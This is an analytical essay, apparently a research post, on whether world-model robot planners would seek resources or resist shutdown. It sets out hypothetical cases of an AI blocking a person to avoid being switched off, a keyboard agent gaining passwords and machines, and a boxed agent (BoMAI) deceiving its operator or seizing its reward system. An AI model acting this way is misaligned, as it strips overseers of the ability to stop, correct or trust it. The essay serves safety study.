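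### Planning in larger steps

A planner can also look farther ahead by using coarser steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, adds a second world model to V-JEPA 2-AC. This model predicts the result of a macro-action, which for the robot arm is four numbers that represent a whole stretch of movement. A high-level planner searches for the two macro-actions that bring the predicted scene closest to the goal photograph. The scene predicted after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal for an ordinary embedding-distance planner, which looks only two small steps ahead. Both planners search again after every step.

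The comparison with a single-level planner shows why $H$ can be a misleading measure of foresight. The single-level planner looked six small steps ahead, three times as far as the low-level planner in the hierarchy, and failed all 100 pick-and-place trials. Given one photograph of the finished job, the hierarchy succeeded in 70% of the trials with a cup and 60% of those with a box. When the researchers gave the single-level planner a photograph of the grasp as a subgoal, it reached 80% with both objects. The world model could already predict the movements well enough, but the planner needed the subgoal to make it grasp the object first. RoboJEPA succeeded in up to 31% of its own pick-and-place trials, which suggests that hierarchy helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary.

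The high-level planner could join the two corridor recordings, since it searches over combinations of movements, including ones that did not occur in that order in training. However, it confines each of the four numbers to the middle 96% of the values seen in training, moving any value outside that range to the nearest end, which keeps the search close to the kinds of movement in the recordings. Its plans also cover only about four seconds, because the training segments lasted at most four seconds and contained two macro-actions each. That is long enough to grasp a cup before moving it, but far too short for most ways of gathering resources.

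Giving the high-level planner more freedom, by using more numbers per macro-action, also led it to propose subgoals that themselves required detours. The short-horizon low-level planner had trouble reaching these subgoals.

*H-JEPA* (2026) stacks more levels and trains them together. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, in its own embedding space, and the higher levels discard details that change too fast to predict. The paper tests the approach on recorded videos of real robots but leaves controlling a real arm to future work. In Yu and Ye's comparison on four simulated tasks, average success was 53% with two levels, 62% with three and 50% with four. On Push-T, success fell from 45% to 17% to 1% as levels were added. So adding levels doesn't extend useful foresight indefinitely, at least with current training. Yu and Ye's single-level planner with a learned cost averaged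 63%.

### Subgoals copied from demonstrations

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) replaces high-level search with a subgoal predictor trained on videos of people or programs completing a task, with no record of the actions. Given the current view and the task, the predictor generates the next three subgoal embeddings. The planner searches for actions that reach the first one and carries them out, and then the predictor generates new subgoals. The method needs no goal photograph because the task is either fixed or described in words.

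This gives the planner the foresight of whoever made the demonstrations. If they fetched a key before going to a door, the robot will too, even if the benefit comes long after its own planning horizon. But the predictor cannot work out that a trip nobody demonstrated would help. The low-level search may find a new way to reach the next subgoal, but it does not choose the subgoal. Masip and colleagues did not test tasks outside a fixed set of instructions.

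One of their failures resembles pursuing an unattainable goal. In a simulated building, a four-legged robot sometimes got stuck against a wall. The version of the predictor that always gives the same answer for the same view kept proposing the same subgoal, and the robot stayed there. A second version, which samples subgoals from a learned distribution, eventually drew one that led the robot away. Neither version proposed more extreme subgoals after repeated failure. The second escaped because it varies its proposals whether or not the robot is stuck.

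Graph Anchors, the planner from Sakib and colleagues, gets its subgoals from the world model's training recordings. It builds a graph by linking frames that follow one another and frames that look alike, then finds the shortest route through it. It could join the two corridor recordings at the moment the robot holds the key, if the images there match. It can use only recorded transitions and those suggested by similar frames. If the graph contains no route to the goal, the planner aims straight at the goal image, as the basic planner does.

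### Searching branches that look worse

The cross-entropy method tends to abandon detours early because it samples near the candidates that already look best. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, replace it with tree search. The planner picks a state already in the tree, simulates an action from it, and adds the predicted result as a new branch. It picks some states because they are close to the goal and others because they lie in parts of the embedding space it has explored little. A branch that at first leads away from the goal can therefore stay in the tree long enough to reach it.

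The hardest real-arm test required the arm to go around a block before pushing it back toward the target. In one example, the distance to the goal stayed flat for about 60% of the movement. One version of tree search solved nine of ten such problems, while the cross-entropy method solved five. The sample is small, and in a simulated room with a doorway the unrefined tree searches did slightly worse than the cross-entropy method. But the real-arm result fits the payback argument, since the gap between the two methods was largest on tasks that required a detour.

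Of these methods, tree search depends least on recorded examples of preparation. If the world model correctly predicts what keys and doors do, the search can find the trip even if no recording contains that sequence of steps or a similar one. It is limited mainly by the number of branches it may try and by a preference for the kinds of action found in the training data.

An infeasible goal makes this planner search longer. Normally it stops soon after a branch comes close enough to the goal. If none does, it uses its whole search budget, then returns the branch that came closest. The longer search is more likely to find an unusual action, but the budget is fixed and does not grow after a failure.

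The table gives one result for each method. The tasks differ, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Method | Task | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destrade and colleagues | Finding a doorway, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| Bai and Xiong | Two-Room | 97% | 100% |
| Yu and Ye | Average of four tasks | 33% | 63% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | U-shaped maze | 82% | 96% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Hardest mazes | 44% | 83% |
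| Masip and colleagues | Walking to a named object | 5% | 91% |
| Sakib and colleagues | Block goals 150 steps away | 5% | 71% |
| Gao and colleagues | All real-arm problems | 77% | 97% |

### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun proposed a design for autonomous machines that combines many of these parts (LeCun, 2022). The machines would learn to predict, reason and plan at several time scales, using a world model, a hierarchy of joint-embedding networks and built-in motivation. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also co-wrote LeWorldModel and the paper by Destrade and colleagues.

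Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a two-part cost module that motivates the agent. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a built-in rule. The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimize the intrinsic cost over the long run.

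The critic is a learned cost-to-go, so this agent could account for later costs even with a short planning horizon. The argument's third premise, that payoffs arrive within the agent's foresight, is part of the design. Today's planners only partly implement that design. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed hierarchical planning among what AI still lacked. The planners of 2026 have begun to plan hierarchically, but the ones described here have no hard-wired costs for harm.

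LeCun thinks hard-wired objectives would keep such agents safe. In a statement reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he argues that AI systems should only be able to fulfil the goals people give them, subject to safety guardrails. He calls these systems objective-driven and says they must respect the guardrails "by construction".

A program that rejects every plan that breaks a rule has an advantage over a system that has merely learned to behave well, because no amount of progress toward the goal can justify an exception. But the program can check only what the world model predicts, using a formula that someone has written. A rule against moving the arm near people doesn't help if the model fails to predict that a person will step forward. The model predicts no scenes beyond step $H$, so past that point the rule can affect the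 plan only through the critic's estimates, which may be wrong.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun argued about this online with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety, and several others. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* collects their comments. LeCun held that machines would not seek power or survival unless people built those drives into them. Russell replied with a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best solution is to press the button, even though the robot has no survival instinct or ill will.

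Suppose the trip takes ten steps, with a 1% chance at each step that the person switches the robot off. The robot delivers the coffee about 90% of the time if it ignores the button, and 99% of the time if it first spends a step pressing it.

Russell says the robot will press the button however small the chance is, which assumes that pressing it has no downside. If each step of delay makes the coffee worth 5% less, pressing is still better when the chance is 1% per step, but not when it is 0.1%. Russell still has a reasonable case, and one is enough to show that a survival instinct is unnecessary.

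If the robot's training recordings included runs that people had cut short, a learned cost-to-go could assign a high remaining cost to getting coffee when a hand is near the switch. A planner with a horizon of one step would then favor moving out of reach, without reasoning about the button or the switch. LeCun's design also counts damage to the agent as a cost in its own right, which Russell's example does not require.

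LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. He said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that designers could add terms to the objective when they see unexpected behavior, much as laws and education shape people. If all this failed, he argued, a second machine built specifically to stop the first would defeat it, given similar computing power.

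The answer about delivery is weakest when the goal is unattainable. A robot sent for coffee in a building that has none never reaches the point where it no longer has a reason to stay on. It would have a reason to press the button for as long as it searched, unless it became certain that there was no coffee.

Adding terms to the objective later is a better answer for machines that people can easily stop and change, which includes every robot arm discussed so far. It is less convincing for a machine with long foresight that can predict the change, because the new term may count as another obstacle under its current objective.

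Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power and discounting, reviewed the exchange as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He often agreed with Russell and with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and said LeCun sometimes made good points. But he thought the discussion was so confused that it might disorient newcomers.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection: nobody knows which intrinsic costs would make a machine controllable and even kind. He accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to such machines, but only if someone solves this hard technical problem first. Intrinsic costs are somewhat like innate drives in people, such as the unpleasantness of pain, and a simple formula for them can reward the wrong thing. For example, a cost for hearing someone cry out falls when the robot helps, but it also falls when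 the robot leaves the room. Hard-wiring the formula only prevents training from altering it, so designers would still have to find the right one.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, an online reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. LeCun expects alignment to be manageable and considers detailed claims about it speculative until someone has a design for human-level AI.

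## What frequent replanning changes

A planner with a one-second horizon can work toward the same goal photograph for days if it replans every second. Unlike a learned cost-to-go or a subgoal, replanning gives the planner no information about what lies beyond its horizon.

Frequent replanning both strengthens and weakens the argument that these planners would take drastic action. The planner resumes pursuing its goal with each new search, so it never gives up on an infeasible one. But it isn't committed to its earlier plans, so a long scheme continues only if every new search chooses the scheme's next step.

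### Persistence without a stopping rule

The basic replanning cycle has no stopping condition, so published tests impose one from outside the planner. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives each planner a budget of 25 to 100 steps and uses the simulator to determine success, with no threshold on embedding distance. Alrasheed and colleagues end an episode when the task succeeds or after 100 control steps. If the goal were infeasible, the simulator would never report success, so the planner would always use its full budget, and a real arm without a budget would continue until someone stopped it.

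A designer could stop the arm once the distance falls below a threshold. But when the goal is infeasible, some distance always remains, and nobody knows in advance how much. If the threshold is lower than that remaining distance, the rule never triggers. Stopping after, say, 20 cycles without progress would work better, though it would cut off some useful detours.

A planner that keeps searching also has more chances to find an unusual action. At 16 seconds per search, V-JEPA 2-AC would search 5,400 times a day and draw 4.3 million candidates in the first rounds alone. A movement with a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn would appear about four times a day. One such draw might not decide the plan, because the planner averages several top-scoring candidates. Repeated failure also doesn't widen the scope of any single search.

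### What a chain of short plans can reach

Suppose the predictions are right, each search finds the best plan, and the planner executes every plan in full. If staying put is an option, no plan ends farther from the goal than it began, though the distance can rise partway through.

If the planner executes only part of each plan, the distance can rise over several replanning points in a row. This happens when the corridor robot with a horizon of 11 walks back to fetch the key. The robot keeps going because the best 11-step plan at each point still begins with the next step toward the key.

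Neither condition limits the total change that a chain of plans can cause. Suppose the arm that can reach 80 cm toward a point 100 cm away can slide its base forward a millimetre with a sharp jerk, and this time can repeat the jerk until the base hits a cabinet 15 cm away. Each jerk lowers the distance slightly, so each search selects another. After 150 jerks, which would take V-JEPA 2-AC about 40 minutes, the arm has dragged its base and cables 15 cm across the floor. Someone who inspected each plan separately would have seen only a one-millimetre movement.

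Frequent replanning doesn't let the planner find detours longer than $H$. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) shows LeWorldModel trying to reach a goal in the next room. The planner moves up to the dividing wall and stops instead of going around through the doorway. In a test with a budget of 50 actions, it succeeded in 1.7% of cases. Replanning at the wall doesn't help, because the view hasn't changed and leads to the same choice.

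A chain can also break by accident. In the corridor, fetching the key from cell 0 is only just worthwhile for a robot with a horizon of 11. If one search misses this plan and the robot takes a single step toward the door, it never goes back. Many planners reduce this risk with a warm start, which begins the next search from the unexecuted part of the old plan. This makes the old plan easier to find again but does not raise its score.

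With a longer execution length $K$, a planner follows each plan for more steps before searching again. LeWorldModel carries out its 25-step plans in full, so it finishes a plan even if a new search halfway through would have led to a different one, and it can take up to 25 steps to respond to a new goal image.

### Plans that put off arriving

A planner is time-inconsistent if it abandons its own plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example. At every step, an agent can collect a single reward or wait for it to grow. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next.

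At the first step, the planner plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 a step later, so it waits again. It keeps postponing in this way and never collects anything. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 and no cutoff would plan to wait twice and collect 3/4, and it would stick to that plan.

A planning horizon that moves forward with the agent can make its plans inconsistent over time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as the agent's failure to anticipate its own actions, and notes that an agent with a fixed final date avoids it. Lengthening the moving horizon does not solve the problem in general, because *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo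 AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated agent procrastinated by planning at every step to take a small immediate reward first and pursue a better, delayed one afterwards, which it never did.

An embedding-distance planner that scores only step $H$ can also keep putting off action. The corridor robot needs 13 steps to fetch the key and reach cell 7, so a horizon of 20 leaves seven to spare. The final distance is the same whether the robot leaves at once or waits seven steps first. If it waits one step and then replans, it has seven spare steps again. Unless something in the score or the search favors an early arrival, it may never set off.

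*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) calls this horizon-reset procrastination, because each replanning resets the deadline. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, they found that the cross-entropy method succeeded in 90% of 50 trials when it executed whole plans of five action blocks, but in only 34% when it replanned after every block. Control theory would instead predict better results from more frequent replanning.

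Bansal and colleagues traced the cause in their own learned controller, which also did worse with frequent replanning, succeeding 52% of the time against 88% when it replanned less often. For a goal one block away, a plan that arrived immediately and one that arrived at the fifth block had the same final distance to four decimal places. When the controller replanned after every block, its distance to the goal fell from 0.49 to a predicted resting level of about 0.10, apparently outside the region that counted as success. Raising the budget from 50 steps to 200 made no difference. After they retrained the controller to arrive as soon as the recorded trajectory did, its success rate with frequent replanning rose to 94%.

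These goals were attainable, but the controller hovered short of them indefinitely. A planner could postpone a drastic preparatory step in the same way. Designers could prevent such delays by having the planner plan to a fixed end of the episode instead of over a moving horizon. However, it would then look much further ahead at the start and be more likely to keep a long plan each time it replanned.

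Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, examine the same mismatch in planners similar to LeWorldModel. When a planner scores step $H$ but executes only $K$ steps before replanning, it never directly carries out the step it scores. Scoring the last executed step instead repaired performance on Push-T and Two-Room. Adding up costs along the plan substantially repaired performance on a broader set of standard tasks.

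Both repairs would make preparation less likely. Scoring at step $K$ shortens the planning horizon to $K$. If the distances are summed, as in the corridor, only a planner with a much longer horizon fetches the key.

Changing the score was much less successful in deceptive navigation, where apparent progress can lead the wrong way. In a version of Two-Room with a far door, the best planner that used a single distance-based or learned cost succeeded 26.5% of the time. Systems that gave waypoints to a local controller succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time, though retrieving the nearest recorded example was also highly competitive.

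### How much new observations help

Alrasheed and colleagues tested what a planner gains by observing the results of its actions. They compared two versions, both of which searched again at every step. One started each search from a new observation, while the other received only the first observation and then relied on its own predictions. They ran 20 episodes on each of 16 simulated robot-arm tasks.

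| Horizon and target | First observation only | New observation every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, image of the finished task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps, image of the finished task | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps, expert subgoals five steps ahead | | 76% |

At the short horizon, an observation corrects the planner's starting point, but the planner still compares five-step plans with a target that may be fifty steps away. Observing helped more when the plan was long enough to reach the target, although the 30-step planners in the table also used six times as much computation. In an earlier test with three encoders and four tasks, the gain from observing at the short horizon was too small to distinguish from chance.

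The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode. At each step, the controller found the expert's frame most similar to the current state and aimed for the frame five steps later. It succeeded in every episode where aiming at the final image had worked, and in 146 more. The trained world model was also necessary, since in the earlier test the same planner with an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, even with the subgoals.

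A chain of five-step plans can therefore complete a much longer task if something else supplies the route, which in this experiment came from an expert who had already completed the task.

Alrasheed and colleagues also withheld new observations for stretches of 1 to 25 control steps while keeping the nearby subgoals. On four variants of familiar tasks, the planner still succeeded more than 90% of the time with ten steps between observations, while a policy learned from demonstrations succeeded less than 30% of the time. Both failed at 25 steps. Covering such a robot's camera might not stop it at once, since it could keep acting on its predictions.

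Other results make it harder to say how much replanning itself contributes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that replanning raised a released planner's success in a maze from 77% to 91%. On Push-T, though, the planner succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes when it used its whole search budget on a single plan, compared with 52 when it divided the same budget among repeated searches.

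*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) found that replanning every four steps instead of every step reduced the number of tasks completed by about as much for a planner with exact predictions as for one with a learned model. Exact predictions have no errors to correct, so at least part of the benefit of frequent replanning came from searching more often and looking further ahead of the moving block.

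Replanning also takes a lot of computation. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that constant replanning can make a robot hesitant, while following one plan for too long makes it slow to react, and argues that the interval should probably vary. *AdaReP* (2026) replans only when the observed state is too far from the plan. On a real Franka arm, it succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, against 34 for replanning at every step, with over 80% fewer queries to the model. Developers therefore have a practical reason to let robots follow their plans for longer.

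### Why the planner does not protect its goal or itself

Omohundro's argument that agents will resist a change of goals applies only to an agent that predicts what its future self will do. A basic embedding-distance planner doesn't predict this. It assumes the robot will carry out all $H$ actions of a plan, even if the planner will search again after the first action.

The planner scores the whole plan against the present goal photograph, even if a movement in the plan would give someone the chance to replace that photograph. The score therefore gives the planner no reason to prevent the replacement or bring it about.

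In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally distinguish two ways an agent that can alter itself may predict the future. It may predict realistically, allowing for how its altered self will act, or ignorantly, as if it would keep acting as before. They prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent predicts realistically and judges the predicted future by its current goals. Such an agent avoids changes that would make it act against those goals.

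The planner is closer to the ignorant agent, so it will not defend its goal but might accidentally destroy its own ability to pursue that goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

Shutdown works in much the same way. Suppose a robot can move one cell closer to its goal at each step, a person will switch it off after four more steps, and blocking the person takes two steps. If its world model doesn't include shutdown, a planner with a horizon of 10 predicts 10 cells of progress from ignoring the person and 8 from blocking them. The robot therefore keeps moving toward the goal, and the person switches it off.

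If the model predicts the shutdown correctly, ignoring the person yields only 4 cells and blocking still yields 8, so the planner blocks. A planner with a horizon of 5 does not block at first, because blocking would yield 3 cells and ignoring the person would yield 4. Two steps later, blocking still yields 3 but ignoring the person yields only 2, so the planner blocks just in time. In this case, frequent replanning would make a short-horizon planner more dangerous, because the shutdown comes earlier in each new plan.

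The result changes when the robot has already reached its residual distance. If an arm stretched out to 80 cm would hold the same position without power, it gains nothing by staying switched on. An infeasible goal then gives the robot no reason to resist being switched off, even if it has a perfect model of the switch. It would have a reason if the arm sagged when the power went off, or if some slow preparation could still bring the arm closer to the goal.

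The planner would have a reason to avoid shutdown only if its world model predicted that someone was about to switch the robot off and that later commands would then have no effect. The lost progress would also have to fall within the horizon or show up in a learned cost-to-go, and some available action would have to prevent the shutdown. The planner would have a reason to protect its goal only if its model also predicted what later searches would do with a new goal photograph, and the planner scored the result against the old one.

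V-JEPA 2-AC has little chance to learn the first of these connections from its training data. The recorded actions are measured hand movements, so if someone stopped the arm, the recording would show an action of zero followed by no movement, not a failed command to move. A team that trained on motor commands and included interrupted runs could supply examples of failed commands without intending to teach the model about shutdown.

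Research on simpler agents shows that whether an agent disables an interruption depends heavily on whether its objective includes the interruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a small world where an agent faces a 50% chance of interruption on the direct route to its goal. It can disable the interruption by taking a longer path over a button. Pressing the button earns the highest expected reward, but agents trained with some learning algorithms are indifferent to the interruption and don't press it.

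*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found a drawback to this indifference. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank whisky in another test world, where drinking makes an agent's later actions unreliable. They ignored anything that might override their chosen actions, whether a person or the whisky. An embedding-distance planner whose model leaves out shutdown may likewise fail to avoid a movement that unplugs its own camera.

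Some planners already account for a small part of their future decisions. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* gives the example of two doors, one of them locked at random. Reaching the goal takes 10 moves through either door if it is unlocked, and trying the locked one first adds 8, so guessing takes 14 moves on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is open adds 2 moves, for a total of 12. Checking the switch has no benefit for a planner that must fix all its actions in advance. The paper's planner compares two possible continuations and can choose between them based on what it expects to observe.

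This makes information worth gathering, but the planner still assumes that its goal will stay the same and that nobody will switch it off. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that knows it will become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance. A planner that modeled its own later searches and predicted that it would procrastinate might therefore have a further reason to prevent those searches from changing the plan, even if no person was trying to interfere.

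*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who altered an agent's utility function to make it indifferent to being switched off. Basic embedding-distance planners are similarly indifferent, but only because their models leave out the switch. Better training data could remove this indifference without any change to the goal or the score.

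## What the action space allows

The argument's fourth premise is that the machine's actions can obtain resources. Whether a robot's actions can do this depends on which commands its controller accepts and what those commands can affect. Even a planner that predicted its own shutdown would need some movement that could prevent it.

### Thirteen centimetres at a time

V-JEPA 2-AC's actions are small changes in the hand's position, orientation and grip. Assran and colleagues describe the limit on each change in position as a ball with a radius of 7.5 centimetres, but they also give a maximum movement of 13 centimetres. That maximum fits a limit of 7.5 centimetres along each of three axes, which would allow a diagonal movement of $7.5\times\sqrt3\approx13$ centimetres.

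This cap exists because larger movements are unusual in the training recordings, which makes the world model's predictions for them less reliable. Any safety benefit is a by-product, and a laboratory with recordings of larger movements would have good reason to raise the cap.

The planner chooses where the hand should go, but not how fast or how hard it moves. A lower-level controller handles the motors, and the planner waits for each movement to finish before sending the next. It therefore can't directly command a violent jerk, but it can choose a destination on the far side of a glass, and the hand may hit the glass on the way.

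Let $\mathcal R_H(s)$ be the set of scenes that some allowed sequence of $H$ actions can produce from the current scene $s$. These are the scenes the planner can compare, to the extent that its world model predicts them correctly. The harms in the table are hypothetical.

| Horizon $H$ | Time at the recordings' pace | Farthest movement | A plan that fits | A harm that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
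| 1 | 0.25 seconds | 13 cm | Push an object, or open or close the gripper | Knock a glass off the edge of the table |
| 5 | 1.25 seconds | 65 cm | Move to a cup, grip it, lift it, carry it, let go | Drop the cup on the floor |
| 30 | 7.5 seconds | 3.9 m on paper | Move several objects, or pick up a tool and use it | Empty a bottle over a computer |

A Franka arm reaches about 85 centimetres from its base, so 14 steps are enough to cross its whole range. A horizon longer than 14 steps lets the planner combine more movements but doesn't let the hand go any farther. V-JEPA 2-AC's training clips contained 15 actions each, so a 30-step plan would be twice as long as any of them.

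As plans get longer, the number of possible plans grows much faster than the distance the hand can travel. If the hand can only move back, stay or move forward along each axis, and the gripper can only be open or closed, there are 54 possible actions, about 459 million five-step plans, and roughly $10^{52}$ plans of 30 steps. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 8,000 candidates per search, which is plenty for one step. At 30 steps, the action space would allow many elaborate plans that the search would almost certainly miss.

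The cap limits how far the gripper moves but not the effects of that movement, so the worst harm a tabletop arm can do depends mostly on what people leave within its reach. Pressing a button takes less than a centimetre of movement, and if the button starts an industrial press, a planner with a horizon of one can start the press. If the gripper already holds a knife, a 13-centimetre movement can injure someone.

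### Sticks, cleared paths and full hands

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, resources never hurt the agent because they "can only lead to more freedom of action". Tarsney notes that the model relies on particular rules for how resources are allocated and how they generate new ones. It is easier to check whether similar rules hold for a robot arm than for a superintelligence.

An arm has the same commands available whatever it acquires. V-JEPA 2-AC always sets values for the same seven numbers under the same cap. But what the arm acquires can change the set of scenes those commands produce, so something is a resource for a robot if having it adds useful scenes to $\mathcal R_H(s)$.

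A tool can add to the scenes a robot arm is able to bring about. Suppose an arm can reach 80 centimetres from its base and a block lies at 85. The arm can't touch the block on its own, but with a 20-centimetre stick in its gripper, it can push the block out to 100 centimetres. Moving a cup that blocks a drawer also adds scenes, because the arm can then open the drawer. Holding an object does too, because the arm can then put it somewhere else. Grasping is therefore the most common way of gaining a resource in experiments with these planners.

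Unlike resources in the formal model, these gains also make some scenes unreachable. An arm with one gripper can't pick up a cup while it is holding a stick, so holding the stick removes some scenes from $\mathcal R_H(s)$ as well as adding others. The arm can put the stick down, but doing so uses some of the steps in its finite horizon.

The goal photograph also discourages the planner from keeping objects in the camera's view. Suppose pushing the block outward with a stick lowers the embedding distance by 4, but the photograph shows an empty gripper, so a visible stick raises the distance by 6. A plan that ends with the stick in the gripper is then worse than doing nothing. The planner will use the stick only if it can also move it out of view before step $H$, so it needs a longer horizon for the stick to be worth using. The photograph does not discourage keeping objects outside the camera's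 view.

Fetching the stick is roughly what the formal model calls a "cheap lunch", since the arm gains 20 centimetres of reach and can return the stick afterwards. But the stick doesn't help the arm get a second arm, a faster computer or a longer stick. The classic argument depends on gains that lead to further gains, and an ordinary tabletop offers only a few, which soon run out. An arm that feeds material into a 3D printer, or operates other machines in a workshop, would have more of these gains available.

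Premise 4 is therefore true of a tabletop arm only in a weak sense. The arm can gain small advantages that help with the task at hand, but it has no obvious way to use them to gain control over anything outside the room.

### Planners on wheels and at keyboards

Mobile robots have a wider range. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) describes PiJEPA, an embedding-distance planner that steers a robot toward the place shown in a goal image. Each action is a displacement and a change of heading. As with V-JEPA 2-AC, the limits on these actions come from the training data. Chahe and Zhou rescale the recorded actions so that nearly all of them lie between −1 and 1, and the planner clips its candidates to that range.

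The search is narrower than those limits suggest. A separate network, trained on recorded journeys and able to take written instructions, proposes a few movements. The planner then draws candidates around them in four rounds of 32. On the scale from −1 to 1, about 95% of the draws for each number fall within 0.1 of the current centre, so the planner mostly refines what the network proposed.

The written instruction affects only which candidates the network proposes. The planner still ranks them by their distance to the goal image. If someone adds "keep away from the stairs", the network may propose safer routes, but the planner doesn't penalize a candidate that goes near the stairs. The instruction therefore makes a dangerous action less likely to be proposed, whereas a cap rules it out.

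A robot like this has no gripper, so it can't collect tools. It could still gain access by going through an open door or into a lift, and it could recharge its battery. Charging is close to the textbook idea of a resource, because a full battery lets the robot reach more places and it can recharge repeatedly. The benefit may come minutes or hours later, in which case a short-horizon planner won't count it unless a learned cost-to-go does.

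Chahe and Zhou compared planned paths with recorded ones, so their results provide little evidence about any of this. With V-JEPA 2 as the encoder, PiJEPA's paths ended an average of 2.88 metres from where the recorded journeys ended, compared with 3.29 metres when the search started without the network's proposals.

An embedding-distance planner that types on a keyboard, with a screenshot as its goal, could satisfy premise 4 in full. Its world model would predict how the screen will look after each command. A password would let the planner run commands it otherwise couldn't, access to a second machine would double its computing power, and a script could keep running after it moves on to something else. Some of these gains would make further gains easier.

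It would also be hard to find a keyboard equivalent of the 13-centimetre cap. Smaller arm movements are usually safer, at least when nothing dangerous is nearby, but the command that deletes a folder can be as short as the one that lists its contents. A goal screenshot gives little protection either, since most of what a command can change never appears on screen.

### An agent in a sealed room

Designers can try to ensure that an agent never benefits from gaining resources, instead of restricting what it can do. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design that does this in theory. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner that could in principle become far more capable than any person.

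BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if the operator doesn't. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.

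Without these restrictions, a capable reinforcement learner would have an incentive to seize control of whatever delivers its reward and to stop people from taking back control. BoMAI has no such incentive to seek power outside the room, because its actions can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it maximizes.

The design needs both the sealed room and the limit to one episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and honest work earns 0.6 per step. If the agent gets control of the reward system, it can collect 1 per step instead. In a sealed room, it has to persuade the operator to leave at step 50 and tamper with the system from outside. With an internet connection, it can take control itself in 20 steps, during which it earns nothing.

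| Setup | Honest work | Taking control | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room, one episode counts | 60 | 30 | Works honestly |
| Sealed room, two episodes count | 120 | 30 + 100 = 130 | Takes control |
| Internet connection, one episode counts | 60 | 80 | Takes control |

BoMAI still has an incentive to gain power inside the room, which also contains the operator. It loses the rest of its reward if the door opens early, so it has a reason to keep the operator talking until the time limit. It also gains from convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that deception is a problem but consider it safe enough to fix by trial and error, because it does not threaten the world outside.

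BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might conclude that its true reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into changing that number by starting some process after leaving the room. The agent would believe that the outside world could still affect its reward, even though the room and the episodes were as designed.

Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favor world models that use little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.5$, a model that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have. Tracking a changing outside world should take more memory than treating it as frozen until the episode ends, so the penalty should eliminate the dangerous models.

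"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with safe models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than a true model of the world. The evidence for this assumption is thin: among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

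The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and nobody could run the algorithm. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other world models. They hope its design features will carry over to practical systems.

A basic embedding-distance planner has a version of the time limit, since nothing after step $H$ affects its score. It has no sealed room, but a slow arm with a short horizon gets some of the same protection, because its effects on the world beyond its table are very unlikely to change the camera view within a second or so.

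The hypothetical planner at a keyboard lacks this protection. A request can reach a computer on another continent and return in a fraction of a second, so a plan of five commands could change something far away and benefit from the result. The same horizon is therefore a much weaker safeguard for software than for an arm. A learned cost-to-go weakens it for both.

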